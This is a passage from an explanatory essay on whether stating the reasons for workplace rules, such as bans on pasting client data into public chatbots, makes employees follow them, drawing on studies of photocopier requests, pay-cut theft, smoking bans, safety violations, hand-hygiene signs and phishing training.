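
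### Accepting the reason and still losing

A junior consultant's firm might require staff to disclose AI use so that managers know which documents to check for invented facts. The consultant might agree that this is a good reason, but disclosure would mostly benefit the manager and the client, while the consultant would risk a lower rating and a smaller bonus. Colleagues who stayed silent would also look more productive.

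The consultant could even serve the rule's purpose while breaking it, by checking every fact but not disclosing the use of AI. A stated reason makes this easier to justify, because the harm it describes no longer seems likely once the facts are checked. But the manager still can't give the document a second check or find out how much the team relies on AI.

A better explanation won't solve this, because the consultant already accepts the reason. Changing how managers respond to disclosure might do more good. Managers at the consulting firm had a reason to welcome disclosure, because those most worried about ChatGPT's risks were less opposed to analysts using it when they knew which work involved it. Yang and colleagues recommend that firms require disclosure but also recognise the work that employees do with AI.

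Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues found two things that reduced the pay penalty for using AI. Workers who kept control of the central creative part of a task recovered most of the lost pay, so it may help to let employees describe their own contribution on a disclosure form instead of just ticking a box for AI. Employment contracts that ruled out such pay cuts also reduced the penalty, but they can't protect an employee's reputation or chances of promotion as easily.

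## Does giving a reason change what people do?

The traffic light experiments gave people a rule without a reason. Since the 1970s, other researchers have varied the explanation people were given, in photocopier queues, factories and offices. They mostly explained a favour or an unwelcome decision rather than a rule, and many measured how people felt about it rather than how they behaved. This matters for AI rules because an employee can think a ban on public chatbots is fair and still paste a client's accounts into one when a report is due.

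### An empty reason at the photocopier

The most famous of these experiments, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), did measure behaviour. Two experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. The rest heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

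| Request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty reason | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real reason | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues argue that people agree to small requests by habit when they hear something that sounds like a reason. A large request makes them pay attention, and an empty reason then works no better than none.

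Popular accounts often leave out the results for the large favour. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, Gelman (2024) criticises a news article and a business book for presenting the experiment as proof that the word "because" persuades people whatever follows it. Gelman combined the results for the small and large favours and found that 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one, so the content of the reason seems to have made a difference.

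The groups were also very small. Only five more people agreed to a small favour when given an empty reason than when given none. Gelman calculates that this 33-point difference has a standard error of 14 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 5 and 60 points. The 18-point advantage of a real reason for large favours could be chance. One of the two experimenters knew what the researchers expected to find, which may have affected how he asked.

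Folkes (1985) repeated the photocopier experiment with different reasons in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* and got a different result. In a study of 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". In two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons like not wanting to wait also got less agreement than the requests from the original experiment. People evidently paid attention to the reason, even for an ordinary favour. This was only a partial replication because Folkes changed the wording. Langer and colleagues replied that the results gave them no cause to change their position that "people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

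Some AI policies come close to giving an empty reason. "Do not use public chatbots, because they are not permitted" sounds like an explanation but only repeats the rule. It might work for a rule that takes staff almost no effort to follow, such as ticking a box to confirm that they used AI. But giving up a chatbot that saves half an hour a day is a large favour, and for large favours the empty reason made no difference, and most people were unwilling to help even when given the real reason.

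A request at a photocopier is still very different from a workplace rule. A stranger made a single request, so nobody had to remember the reason for months, and "I'm in a rush" described the stranger's own needs rather than a harm to someone else.

### Theft after a pay cut

The best-known workplace study of explanations and behaviour took place at a manufacturer that had lost two large contracts. Instead of laying people off, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, Greenberg (1990) used the cut to test whether explaining it better would reduce theft.

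At Plant A, the company president met staff for about 90 minutes, showed them cash flow charts, and spent an hour answering questions and repeatedly expressing regret. At Plant B, a vice president announced the pay cut in about 15 minutes, blamed the lost contracts, and offered to take one or two questions before catching a plane. Plant C kept its normal pay. Greenberg measured theft as the percentage of stock that could not be accounted for. Headquarters staff who did not know what Greenberg was testing checked the stock at each plant every week.

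| Plant | Explanation | Average theft during the cut | Resignations during the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (pay cut) | 90 minutes, from the president | 5.7% | 1 |
| B (pay cut) | 15 minutes, from a vice president | 8.9% | 12 |
| C (normal pay) | None needed | 3.7% | 0 |

The three plants had similar theft rates before the pay cut and after normal pay returned. During the cut, theft was 5.2 percentage points higher at Plant B than at Plant C, but only 2.0 points higher at Plant A, where staff got the fuller explanation. The extra theft was therefore about 60% lower at Plant A than at Plant B. At Plant B, 23% of the remaining staff resigned.

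These are large differences in real behaviour, but only one plant received each version of the explanation. Greenberg assigned the versions at random, but with only two plants this does little to rule out other differences between them. Greenberg acknowledges that Plant B's staff may have been more tolerant of stealing, or less inclined to believe that the cut was temporary. The paper is also inconsistent about which staff better understood the basis for their pay. According to the text, it was Plant A's staff, but in the table of questionnaire scores Plant B's staff score far higher. Two swapped rows would account for this, but it is an awkward error in the check on whether the explanation worked as intended.

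The study is also easy to misapply to written rules, because staff at both plants heard a reason for the cut. Plant A's staff got more detail, more sympathy, more time and a more senior speaker, and Greenberg could not separate the effects of these differences. An AI policy with one sentence of explanation under each rule is more like the 15-minute explanation at Plant B.

Neither speaker explained why staff shouldn't steal. The explanation was about the pay cut, and it probably reduced theft by making people less resentful. If the same is true of AI rules, a company that carefully explains why it is banning a popular chatbot might get better compliance with its other rules too, because staff feel decently treated. That benefit wouldn't depend on anyone understanding what the chatbot rule protects.

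### Acceptance of a smoking ban

A smoking ban is a closer match for an AI use rule, because it also prohibits something that some employees do every day and others never do. In *Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work-Site Smoking Ban*, Greenberg (1994) studied how 732 clerical workers responded to the announcement of a smoking ban. The announcements varied in how much information they gave about the need for the ban and how much concern they expressed for the people it would affect. More information and more concern each made workers more willing to accept the ban, and workers were most willing when an announcement included both.

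Heavy smokers accepted the smoking ban least, but their acceptance rose the most when they heard a thorough and sympathetic explanation. The presentation made no difference to non-smokers' acceptance. By analogy, explaining a chatbot ban might have the most effect on staff who use chatbots constantly, and very little on those who have never used one. A company-wide survey could miss this effect if most staff had no strong feelings about the rule.

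However, the workers filled in the questionnaire immediately after the announcement, before any smoker had worked under the ban. The study shows that explaining a ban can make it more acceptable to the people it affects most. It did not measure whether the smokers stopped smoking at work.

A later study of a smoking ban, Rodell and Colquitt (2009), followed employees for longer. It asked them how fair the ban seemed three months after it began, and had other people rate how much they supported it. Employees who felt they had been treated respectfully were rated as more supportive. These ratings are better evidence than people's reports about themselves straight after a meeting, but they still measure an attitude, and a smoker who speaks well of the ban may still break it.

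### What the pooled results measure

The evidence for explanations looks strong in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) pooled 54 independent samples and found that explanations had strong effects on how fair people thought a decision was and how they responded to it. Explanations helped more when the decision had gone against the person hearing them, as a ban on a useful tool would.

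The trade publication PLANSPONSOR reports on this research in *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, saying that employees are about 43% less likely to retaliate after an unpleasant decision if they receive an adequate explanation. That figure doesn't measure rule-breaking alone. According to Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, Shaw and colleagues counted anger, blame and stress as retaliation, along with theft and complaints. Their category for cooperation likewise combined motivation with performance. An explanation could therefore have a large average effect by calming people down, without changing how often they break a rule.

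Another problem, which Bobocel and Zdaniuk point out, is that workplace researchers typically ask employees whether their employer explained a decision adequately, instead of controlling what the employer told them. Someone who is furious about a decision will probably also call the explanation poor, so the anger could be causing the low opinion of the explanation rather than the reverse.

Shaw and colleagues also compared two kinds of explanation, excuses and justifications, and found that excuses worked better. In an excuse, the manager admits that the decision is bad for staff but denies responsibility for it. In a justification, the manager takes responsibility but argues that the decision is not so bad, often because it serves a more important goal. For a chatbot ban, "Our insurer won't cover us unless we ban these tools" would be an excuse, and "We are banning these tools to protect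 our clients" would be a justification.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that stated reasons will make people follow AI rules, because a statement of what a rule protects is usually a justification. But the excuse about the insurer may only stop staff from blaming their manager. Unlike a justification, it doesn't help them understand what could happen to a client's accounts or decide whether a new tool falls under the ban. Excuses can also weaken a manager's authority. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe an experiment in which people imagined a manager turning down their request. Participants found the manager more likeable but a weaker leader when the manager shifted responsibility to someone else.

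Another meta-analysis, *The effect of rationale on motivation and performance outcomes* (Steingut, Patall and Trimble, 2017), deals with a different situation, in which people receive a reason for doing a task. This is relevant to rules that ask staff to do something, such as checking every citation in a document. It is less relevant to prohibitions, because working harder at an assigned task that seems worthwhile differs from giving up a tool that makes the task easier.

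### Making a rule one's own

Self-determination theory is one explanation of how a reason could change behaviour as well as feelings. It is among the most widely applied theories of motivation, and Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) reviewed sixty meta-analyses that test its principles. It distinguishes controlled motivation, in which people act because of pressure, from autonomous motivation, in which they act because they value what they are doing.

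Suppose a new employee hears that client data must stay out of public chatbots. At first, they might obey only because the company monitors the network. Later, they might obey because they would feel guilty if they didn't. Both are controlled motivation, although the second kind of pressure comes from the employee's own conscience. If they come to care about keeping clients' finances private, and see the rule as a way to do that, their motivation has become autonomous. They should then follow the rule even on their own phone, where the company can't see them.

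Psychologists call this change internalisation. Howard, Slemp and Wang (2024) describe it as people coming to value their own behaviour more deeply, and trace the idea to a 1994 paper by Deci and co-authors. In the theory, this happens when people's basic psychological needs are met, meaning they feel that they have some choice, are capable and belong. A stated reason helps because it gives people something to value. An employee told only "Do not paste client data into public chatbots" has nothing to value except the rule and whoever wrote it.

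A reason won't make a rule seem relevant to everyone. Vansteenkiste, Haerens and Reeve (2018) describe when a reason makes an activity seem relevant to the person who has to do it. A lawyer may care a lot about a client's privacy but little about the firm's security certification, even though the same rule protects both. The theory also implies that a reason works less well when it comes with threats, because pressure encourages people to obey to avoid punishment. An employer who puts a reason and a sanction notice in the same paragraph may therefore make the reason less effective, though the notice may still be worth including.

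Howard and colleagues report that students with more autonomous motivation tend to be more engaged and persistent. Persistence matters for AI rules because employees have to keep following them long after reading the policy. But this is a correlation, and students who persist may come to value their work because they are doing well at it.

Legate, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found limited support for part of the theory in *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 25,718 people in 89 countries. Some people read a message that encouraged them to keep their distance from others by emphasising their own choice, some read a forceful and shaming message, and some read no message. Those who read the supportive message felt less inclined to defy the advice than those who read the shaming one, but the type of message had no effect on whether people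 intended to keep their distance.

People's existing motives did predict their intentions. Legate and colleagues found that people who valued social distancing were less defiant and more willing to keep it up, in the short and long term. People who distanced because of pressure were more defiant and less willing to continue in the long term. This fits the theory, but it suggests that it is hard to get people to value a behavior with a single message.

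The experiment doesn't cleanly test the effect of giving a reason, because the messages also differed in tone and in how much choice they offered. Most people must have known already why they were supposed to keep their distance during the pandemic, so they had little to learn from a message. Many AI rules are less familiar, so explaining for the first time what a chatbot company may do with a document could have more effect. Still, the kinder message didn't even change what people said they would do, which is a reason not to assume that making people less resentful will change their behaviour.

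### Reasons that don't convince

Giving a poor reason can be worse than giving none. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe an experiment in which people considered a diversity policy less fair when it came with an inadequate excuse than when it came with no explanation. In another, people found bad news less fair and more manipulative when it came with a polite message or an apology, but no real information, than when it came alone. A notice such as "For security reasons, and with apologies for the inconvenience, public chatbots are no longer available" could easily have the same effect.

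Staff may also notice that a reason doesn't match what the employer does. For example, a company might ban a public chatbot because "AI companies can't be trusted with client data", then introduce an approved tool built on the same company's model. There may be a good explanation, such as a contract that prevents the AI company from keeping the data. But if the policy doesn't mention the contract, staff could reasonably conclude that the stated reason was never the real one.

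Whether people believe a reason depends partly on who gives it. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report a study of a hospital reorganisation in which nurses were more willing to accept management's explanation if they had a good relationship with the hospital and if their colleagues accepted it. In a study of layoffs, employees who kept their jobs thought the process was fairer if they first heard the news from their own manager. Many employees first learn of an AI rule from a document on the company intranet. They can't ask questions there, and a colleague may already have dismissed the document.

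### Reasons that invite exceptions

Someone can find a reason convincing and still decide that it doesn't apply to them. An Oxford college once put up a sign asking people to "keep off the grass—unless you have a good reason". Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) use this sign in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* to introduce a mathematical model of why most rules are stricter.

In the model, each person first decides whether to contribute to a shared effort. Contributing costs them γ and brings the others a benefit of β, which is larger than γ. But with probability p, a person faces real hardship, and contributing then costs them γ_H. Because γ_H is larger than β, the group as a whole is better off if they don't contribute.

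The others can see that someone failed to contribute, but not always why. With probability ε, they mistake a person who shirked without facing hardship for one who faced it. They then decide whether to trust that person in later dealings, and being trusted is worth b. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures each person's patience, meaning how much they value future benefits compared with immediate ones.

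Lie-Panis and colleagues compare two norms. Under the rigid norm, anyone who fails to contribute loses the others' trust, whatever the excuse. Shirking therefore saves γ now and costs b later, and a person who isn't facing hardship contributes if

δ ≥ γ / b.

Under the flexible norm, people who appear to have a good excuse keep the others' trust. A shirker now loses b only if the excuse fails, which happens with probability 1 − ε, so a person contributes if

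δ ≥ γ / ((1 − ε) b).

The condition for contributing is harder to meet under the flexible norm, and it gets harder as excuses become easier to fake. In an example from Lie-Panis and colleagues, with γ = 0.5 and b = 2, everyone with a δ of at least 0.25 contributes under the rigid norm. If a false excuse works 40% of the time, only people with a δ of at least 0.42 contribute under the flexible norm. People with a δ between 0.25 and 0.42 are the opportunists, who contribute only when excuses don't count.

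The rigid norm also leads some very patient people to contribute to the shared effort when they face real hardship. With the paper's values of β = 0.75 and γ_H = 2, each of these contributions leaves the group 1.25 worse off, while each contribution from an opportunist leaves it only 0.25 better off. It therefore takes five contributions from opportunists to make up for one from a person who should have been excused. The flexible norm is more efficient while people can trust one another. But if there are too many opportunists, people can't safely trust someone with an excuse, and only the rigid norm can keep them cooperating.

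In an office, contributing could mean spending 20 minutes removing client details from a document before using a chatbot. Hardship could be an emergency in which the delay would hurt the client more than the risk of a leak. A manager who finds out that someone skipped this step often can't tell whether there was an emergency. Lie-Panis and colleagues predict that rules will be strict where excuses are easy to fake and people don't know one another well, and flexible in close teams. By this logic, a firm with thousands of staff needs strict AI rules more than a partnership of five does.

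The model covers excuses but not stated reasons, so applying it to explained rules takes an extra step. A reason can supply the excuse, as it does for the employee who deletes a client's name and pastes in the rest. Someone who knows that the chatbot company may keep the text can say they deleted the conversation afterwards. A manager would find this hard to check, and the employee may sincerely believe deleting it solved the problem.

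But an employer can give a reason without accepting excuses. Drivers know what red lights are for, and they still have to stop at one when the road is empty. In the model, opportunists follow the rule because they would lose trust by breaking it, and an employer can apply the same consequences whether or not it explains the rule. A policy could explain the danger to clients and add that deleting the conversation, removing names or being in a hurry does not excuse a breach. This would remove those excuses for people who worry about the consequences, though it might not stop someone who has privately decided that their case is harmless.

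### When a tool's terms change

A reason can also go out of date. Suppose a company tells its staff not to paste client data into a public chatbot because "the chatbot trains on your data", and the chatbot's provider later stops doing this. An employee who hears about the change could conclude that the rule no longer applies, even though the provider might still store the data and could suffer a breach. Without the stated reason, the employee would not have had these grounds for ignoring the rule.

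A provider's terms can also become less protective. A company might approve a tool because it does not train on users' data, and the provider might later start doing so. Employees who know only that the tool is approved would have no reason to question its use. Those who know why it was approved might see the new terms and ask whether they should stop. Giving the reason could therefore make an approval safer, even though it can weaken a ban, provided that somebody reads the terms.

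A reason for a rule can go out of date quickly if it describes how one product currently works, as "The chatbot trains on your data" does. A reason for the same rule that describes what the company is trying to protect is likely to last longer.

| Reason given for the client-data rule | If the chatbot stops training on users' data | If a client call includes an AI note-taker run by another company |
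|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot trains on your data." | The rule seems to have lapsed | Staff would have to find out whether the note-taker trains on recordings |
| "Client data must stay on systems we control." | The rule still applies | The rule seems to apply |
| "Our clients have not agreed to share their data with AI companies." | The rule still applies | The rule seems to apply unless the client agrees |

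Broader reasons last longer but are vaguer, and research on explanations at work generally favours detail. An employer could give both kinds of reason. The policy could state that client data must stay on systems the company controls, then give the chatbot's current terms as an example, with the date someone last checked them. The broader reason would still apply if those terms changed.

### Cases the rule's authors did not foresee

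The strictness of a rule given without a reason is an advantage only if the rule fits the case. Suppose an employee wants a chatbot to shorten a client's published press release about its annual results. A rule against pasting client data into public chatbots seems to forbid this, although the information is already public. Someone who knows that the rule is meant to protect confidential information can see that none would be disclosed. Someone who doesn't will either waste time or ignore the rule, and ignoring it could teach them that the policy is not worth taking seriously. The flexible norm in Lie-Panis and colleagues' model keeps the efficiency of allowing such exceptions, but this depends on the employer being able to trust staff to judge them honestly.

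People who know the reason for a rule can also apply it more widely than its wording requires, as with the free translation website. A rule about pasting does not mention a browser extension that reads every open page, but an employee who knows that client data must stay on the company's own systems can recognise the danger. The model does not cover this effect, because everyone in it already knows what counts as contributing. But the effect is probably the best argument for explaining AI rules in particular, because new tools appear much faster than most companies rewrite their policies.

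The employee still has to know what the tool does, which the State Farm lawyer did not. People also have more incentive to look for exceptions to a rule than for other cases it should cover. Someone with a deadline will quickly notice that a press release is already public, but has little reason to wonder where a convenient browser extension sends its data.

An employer can allow for this by letting staff use the reason to widen a rule but not to narrow it. If a new tool seems to pose the danger the rule describes, staff should treat the rule as covering it. If the rule seems pointless in a particular case, such as when the "client data" is a press release, they should ask before making an exception. This keeps much of the benefit of explaining the rule and gives opportunists fewer excuses to break it, but only if someone answers questions quickly, because employees with a deadline that day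 will not wait several days for an answer.

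## What have safety and security research learned about explaining rules?

Dangerous industries relied on written rules long before offices had chatbots, and many of those rules protect the workers who must follow them. If knowing the reason for a rule were enough to get it followed, workers should obey these rules better than almost any others.

People can break a rule even when they understand the reason for it. British Rail's rule book told shunters, who joined railway wagons together, to stay out from between the wagons until everything had stopped moving. The shunters almost certainly knew why. But sometimes the shackle was too short to connect unless the buffers were squeezed together, which happened only as the wagons met. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the psychologist James Reason (2008) explains that the only immediate way to couple such wagons was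 to stand between them as they came together. In British Rail's last years, buffers trapped and killed what Reason calls an "unacceptable number" of shunters every year.

### Four kinds of violation

Safety researchers call a deliberate breach like this a violation, to distinguish it from an error such as forgetting a step. Reason, who studied violations with the psychologists Parker and Lawton, sorts them by cause.

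| Kind of violation | What leads to it | Example from safety | Possible example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A shortcut has become a habit | Walkers wear a muddy track across a park instead of using the path | An employee pastes every email into a chatbot to fix the grammar |
| Optimising | The person wants more excitement or interest than the task offers | A ship's officer sails close to another vessel to show off | A developer gives an unapproved AI agent access to company files to see what it can do |
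| Situational | The job seems impossible within the rule | A shunter stands between moving wagons | The approved tool can't open a client's file, and the work is due today |
| Exceptional | Something rare happens, often an emergency | A worker climbs into a gas-filled pit to rescue a colleague | An engineer pastes customer records into a chatbot while trying to restore a failed website |

A stated reason is probably most useful against routine violations, which people drift into when a shortcut seems harmless and nobody objects. But people have to hear the reason early, before the shortcut becomes a habit. *Bending the Rules*, a paper by Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues on rule-breaking in the oil and gas industry, describes routine violations becoming so automatic that people no longer notice them. Someone who pastes emails into an AI tool without thinking won't stop to remember why they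 shouldn't.

Even thorough training can fail in an emergency. According to Reason, there have been several accidents in which a worker collapsed from fumes in a pit and a colleague who had learned to stay out and radio for help jumped in anyway.

Situational violations can also turn into routine ones. Reason observes that people who are forced to break a rule often find that breaking it makes work easier, and keep doing it. If a company's approved AI tool is down for a week, some staff may switch to a public chatbot and still be using it long after the approved tool is fixed.

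Companies can cause situational violations by adding too many rules. After an accident, managers typically amend the procedures to prohibit whatever contributed to it. Each amendment shortens the list of permitted actions, but the work still requires the same actions. A company that responds to every data leak by banning another AI tool could cause situational violations in this way, even if it has a good reason for each ban.

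### What workers say about breaking rules

Lawton surveyed British railway shunters about the rules they broke and concluded that they mostly saw their violations as well-intentioned attempts to get the job done. Reason lists similar explanations from petrochemical workers. Some said the job would never get done if they followed the procedures to the letter. Others did not know a procedure existed, assumed they already knew what was in it, or preferred to rely on their own skill. In a survey of 4,000 people at one plant, 56% of operators and 51% of managers used unofficial instructions that workers had written for themselves, known as "black books".

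Explaining what a procedure protects would do little about most of these problems, since many of these workers would never open the document.

Hudson and colleagues report a 1996 survey of 182 operators and supervisors on North Sea oil and gas installations. Four things predicted who broke the rules: expecting to have to bend them to get the work done, feeling skilled enough to manage without them, seeing opportunities for shortcuts, and poor planning of the work. Together they accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking. Supervision and punishment on their own accounted for 20%, and adding them to the other four raised the total by only a few percentage points.

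These workers' intentions didn't predict whether they followed the rules. Most meant to follow them, but many broke them anyway. Hudson and colleagues therefore advise managers to ask people what they expect they will have to do instead of what they intend to do. The same advice applies to research on AI rules. An employee may sincerely tell a researcher that they intend to keep client data out of public chatbots, but asking whether they expect to finish this week's work without using one would reveal more.

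The survey is weaker evidence than it seems that intentions and punishment don't affect rule-breaking. If nearly everyone means well and faces the same penalties, neither can explain why some people break more rules than others. Hudson and colleagues accept this, and suggest that Shell, where they did the research, had already dealt with both problems. Similarly, if everyone at a company knows what a rule protects, that knowledge can't explain why some people obey it and others don't, but explaining the rule could still help at a company where few people know. The strongest predictor may also be partly circular, since people who often bend the rules will expect to do so again.

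An earlier offshore survey suggests that people with little history of breaking rules may still be willing to break them. About 56% of respondents reported no major history of rule-breaking, but most of those (34% of all respondents) had attitudes suggesting that they would break a rule without much discomfort if the need arose. Likewise, some employees who have never broken an AI rule may not yet have found a tool they wanted to use enough to break one.

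Hudson and colleagues rank training people about "the real risks and the possible consequences" among the less effective remedies for rule violations. They worry that extra knowledge makes people feel capable of working without the rules. The ranking seems to rest on their surveys and experience, not on a trial that compared the remedies. But the concern is plausible for AI. A course on how chatbots handle data could make employees confident enough to decide for themselves which client documents are safe to paste.

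### Should workers follow rules or adapt them?

Whether a rule needs a reason depends partly on what people think rules are for. In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) reviewed research since 1986 on safety rules and found two competing views.

In the top-down view, experts work out the safest way to do a job, and management imposes it as a fixed limit on what workers may do. Under this view, violations are bad behaviour that managers should suppress, and giving a reason for a rule is optional. A reason may make workers more willing to obey, but they aren't supposed to use it to decide anything.

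In the bottom-up view, workers are the experts, and much of their skill is in adapting rules to situations that rule-writers can't fully predict. They can't sensibly adapt a rule without knowing what it is meant to achieve, so the reason for it is essential.

A reason can also help people who are trying to obey. Hudson and colleagues describe an instruction from the nuclear industry to "open and close the valve". The writer wanted people to check quickly that the valve worked and leave it open, as it was before. But people often followed the instruction exactly and left the valve closed. A few more words, such as "to check that it moves", might have prevented this.

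Following a rule can even be fatal. In 1988, an explosion set fire to Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The emergency procedures required everyone to gather in the galley area of the accommodation, which was directly in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who obeyed died. Reason notes that the survivors included divers who ignored the instructions, went down to the bottom of the platform, and reached a rescue boat by rope and ladder. Knowing the rule's purpose would not have been enough to save the others, who also needed to realise that the galley was no longer safe.

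*The fog of work*, by Hartley, Dainty and colleagues, summarises the practical drawbacks of each view. The top-down approach suits beginners and the few rules that nobody should ever break, but it works badly in unusual cases and encourages managers to blame workers. The bottom-up approach is better suited to the messiness of real work, but its rules are hard to audit and hard for beginners to learn.

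Hartley and colleagues also studied how people use safety rules in healthcare, construction and logistics, through interviews, focus groups and 25 days of observation in each organisation. Workers combined both approaches. Delivery drivers, for example, used formal lifting training, their own experience and colleagues' tricks to get furniture into customers' homes. The researchers found that adapting the rules did not necessarily make the work less safe.

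But a driver can feel how heavy a sofa is, while an employee can't see how long a chatbot company keeps the text or who can read it. Employees can judge whether a chatbot has written a good summary, but even a very experienced accountant may know little about what happens to the data. This suggests letting staff help decide which tasks AI may be used for, while keeping the rules on client data fixed.

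To combine the two views, Hale and Borys recommend that the people who follow a rule discuss it regularly with their immediate supervisors, who can then consult technical, safety and legal experts. For example, an accountant might tell a manager that the rule on client data stops staff from summarising published press releases, and the legal team could then amend it. Staff would learn the reason for the rule, and the employer would learn where it doesn't fit. Hale and Borys proposed this for companies to test, so it isn't yet evidence that such discussions improve compliance.

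### When managers ignore the danger

An explanation is less convincing if managers act as though the danger doesn't matter. In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, against shipping regulations, and capsized. Everyone on board would have understood why a ferry should close its doors. But according to Reason, only two officers were available to supervise three operations in different parts of the ship. The captain couldn't see the doors and assumed they were shut unless someone reported otherwise. Management had earlier refused to install warning lights on the bridge because of the expense, though the lights later went into other ferries in the fleet for a few hundred pounds each.

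Safety researchers describe such failures as problems of safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation deals with danger. They often measure it by asking employees how seriously their organisation takes safety, and they call these perceptions safety climate.

One problem with this research is that companies with a poor safety culture may also keep poor injury records. *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis by Beus, cites a 2009 US government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. An employer could have the same problem with AI rules. If it explains the rules, disciplines everyone who admits to a breach, and then sees fewer reports, it can't tell whether the explanation worked or staff have learned to keep quiet.

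### Signs above the soap dispenser

The most useful safety experiment on stated reasons took place in an American hospital. Health workers commonly wash their hands less than half as often as they should. In *It's Not All About Me*, Grant and Hofmann (2011) tested whether a sign could change this and whether it mattered whom the sign mentioned.

Researchers randomly assigned one of three signs to each of 66 soap and gel dispensers. One read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases", and another "Hand hygiene prevents patients from catching diseases". The third read only "Gel in, wash out", a slogan from the hospital's managers that gave no reason. A team that didn't know what the researchers expected weighed the contents of each dispenser to measure how much staff used in the two weeks before and after the signs went up.

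| Sign | Share of soap or gel used before | Share used after |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| Protects you | 35.5% | 34.0% |
| Protects patients | 37.3% | 54.2% |

Use rose by 17 percentage points under the sign about patients and ended up significantly higher than under either of the other signs. The sign that gave the staff's own health as the reason did no better than the slogan that gave no reason.

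Grant and Hofmann suggest that health workers overestimate their own immunity because they have skipped washing their hands many times without falling ill, and when they do fall ill, they can't tell whether dirty hands were the cause. Health workers are more realistic about the risk to patients, whom they think of as vulnerable.

The slogan is an imperfect comparison because "Gel in, wash out" tells staff when to clean their hands, while the other two signs give a reason but no instruction. The two signs that give reasons are easier to compare because they differ by only one word. Weighing dispensers also can't show who used them, so a few enthusiastic staff, or even patients, could have affected the results.

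Grant and Hofmann therefore ran a second experiment nine months later in eight other units of the hospital. Trained observers secretly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after contact with patients. In the four units with the sign about patients, staff did so on 80.7% of occasions before the signs went up and 89.2% afterwards. In the four units with the sign about staff, the rate stayed at about 80%. Both signs gave a reason, so only the first experiment shows that a reason can work better than none. Each sign was also tested in only four units, so some other change in one or two of them could have influenced the result.

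Both experiments covered only two weeks with the signs up, and Grant and Hofmann warn that improvements in hand hygiene often fade. A larger trial found no statistically significant improvement. In *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, Vander Weg, Perencevich and colleagues (2019) put up signs about how hand cleaning benefits patients in 58 units of nine US hospitals, and observed staff for about six months. Hand cleaning went from 48.9% to 50.1% on entering a patient's room, and from 63.8% to 65.2% on leaving.

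The trial doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. It tested how often hospitals should change their signs, so every unit got the message about patients, and no unit got a different reason or no reason for comparison. Some units may already have had similar signs. The researchers also made fewer observations than they had planned. Still, they recorded more than 32,000 opportunities for hand cleaning, and a rise of eight or nine points would have been hard to miss. The effect of a well-chosen reason on a sign is probably smaller or less reliable than Grant and Hofmann's experiments suggest.

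Doctors and nurses already know that washing their hands protects patients, so when the sign worked, it must have been by reminding them as they walked past the soap. The closest equivalent for an AI rule would be an on-screen message when an employee opens a public chatbot, reminding them that their clients have not agreed to share their data.

### Training that few people finish

Security departments have tried explaining risks on a much larger scale, especially the risk of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

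*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly divided more than 19,500 employees into five groups and sent them fake phishing emails about once a month for eight months in 2023. When people in four of the groups clicked on a link, they saw one of four kinds of training page. Those in the fifth group saw only an error message.

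Training reduced the average share of people who clicked on phishing emails by only about 2 percentage points. The content of the emails mattered far more: 1 to 2% of people fell for the least convincing ones, and more than 30% fell for the most convincing. The organisation also required everyone to complete security training once a year, but people who had completed it recently were no less likely to click.

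One reason is that few people paid attention to the training page. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the training. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email. This may overstate the benefit, because people who finish their training may be more careful anyway. People who completed more of the static pages, which they only had to read, were more likely to click on later phishing emails.

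An explanation of an AI rule would have little effect if staff treated it the same way. Suppose 100 employees would otherwise paste client data into a chatbot. If 24 of them read the explanation and it persuaded 19% of those, four or five would change their behaviour. If all 100 read it, 19 would, assuming the reluctant readers were just as easy to persuade.

The trial is weaker evidence of whether a reason persuades the people who do read it. Phishing training mainly teaches people how to recognise a fake email, not why they should avoid one. People also usually click on phishing links by mistake, while an employee who pastes a client's accounts into a chatbot knows what they are pasting.

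Other large trials have been no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021) followed 14,000 employees of another company for 15 months and showed a training page to half of those who clicked on a phishing email. In the training group, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without training. The researchers suggest that the training may have made people more susceptible.

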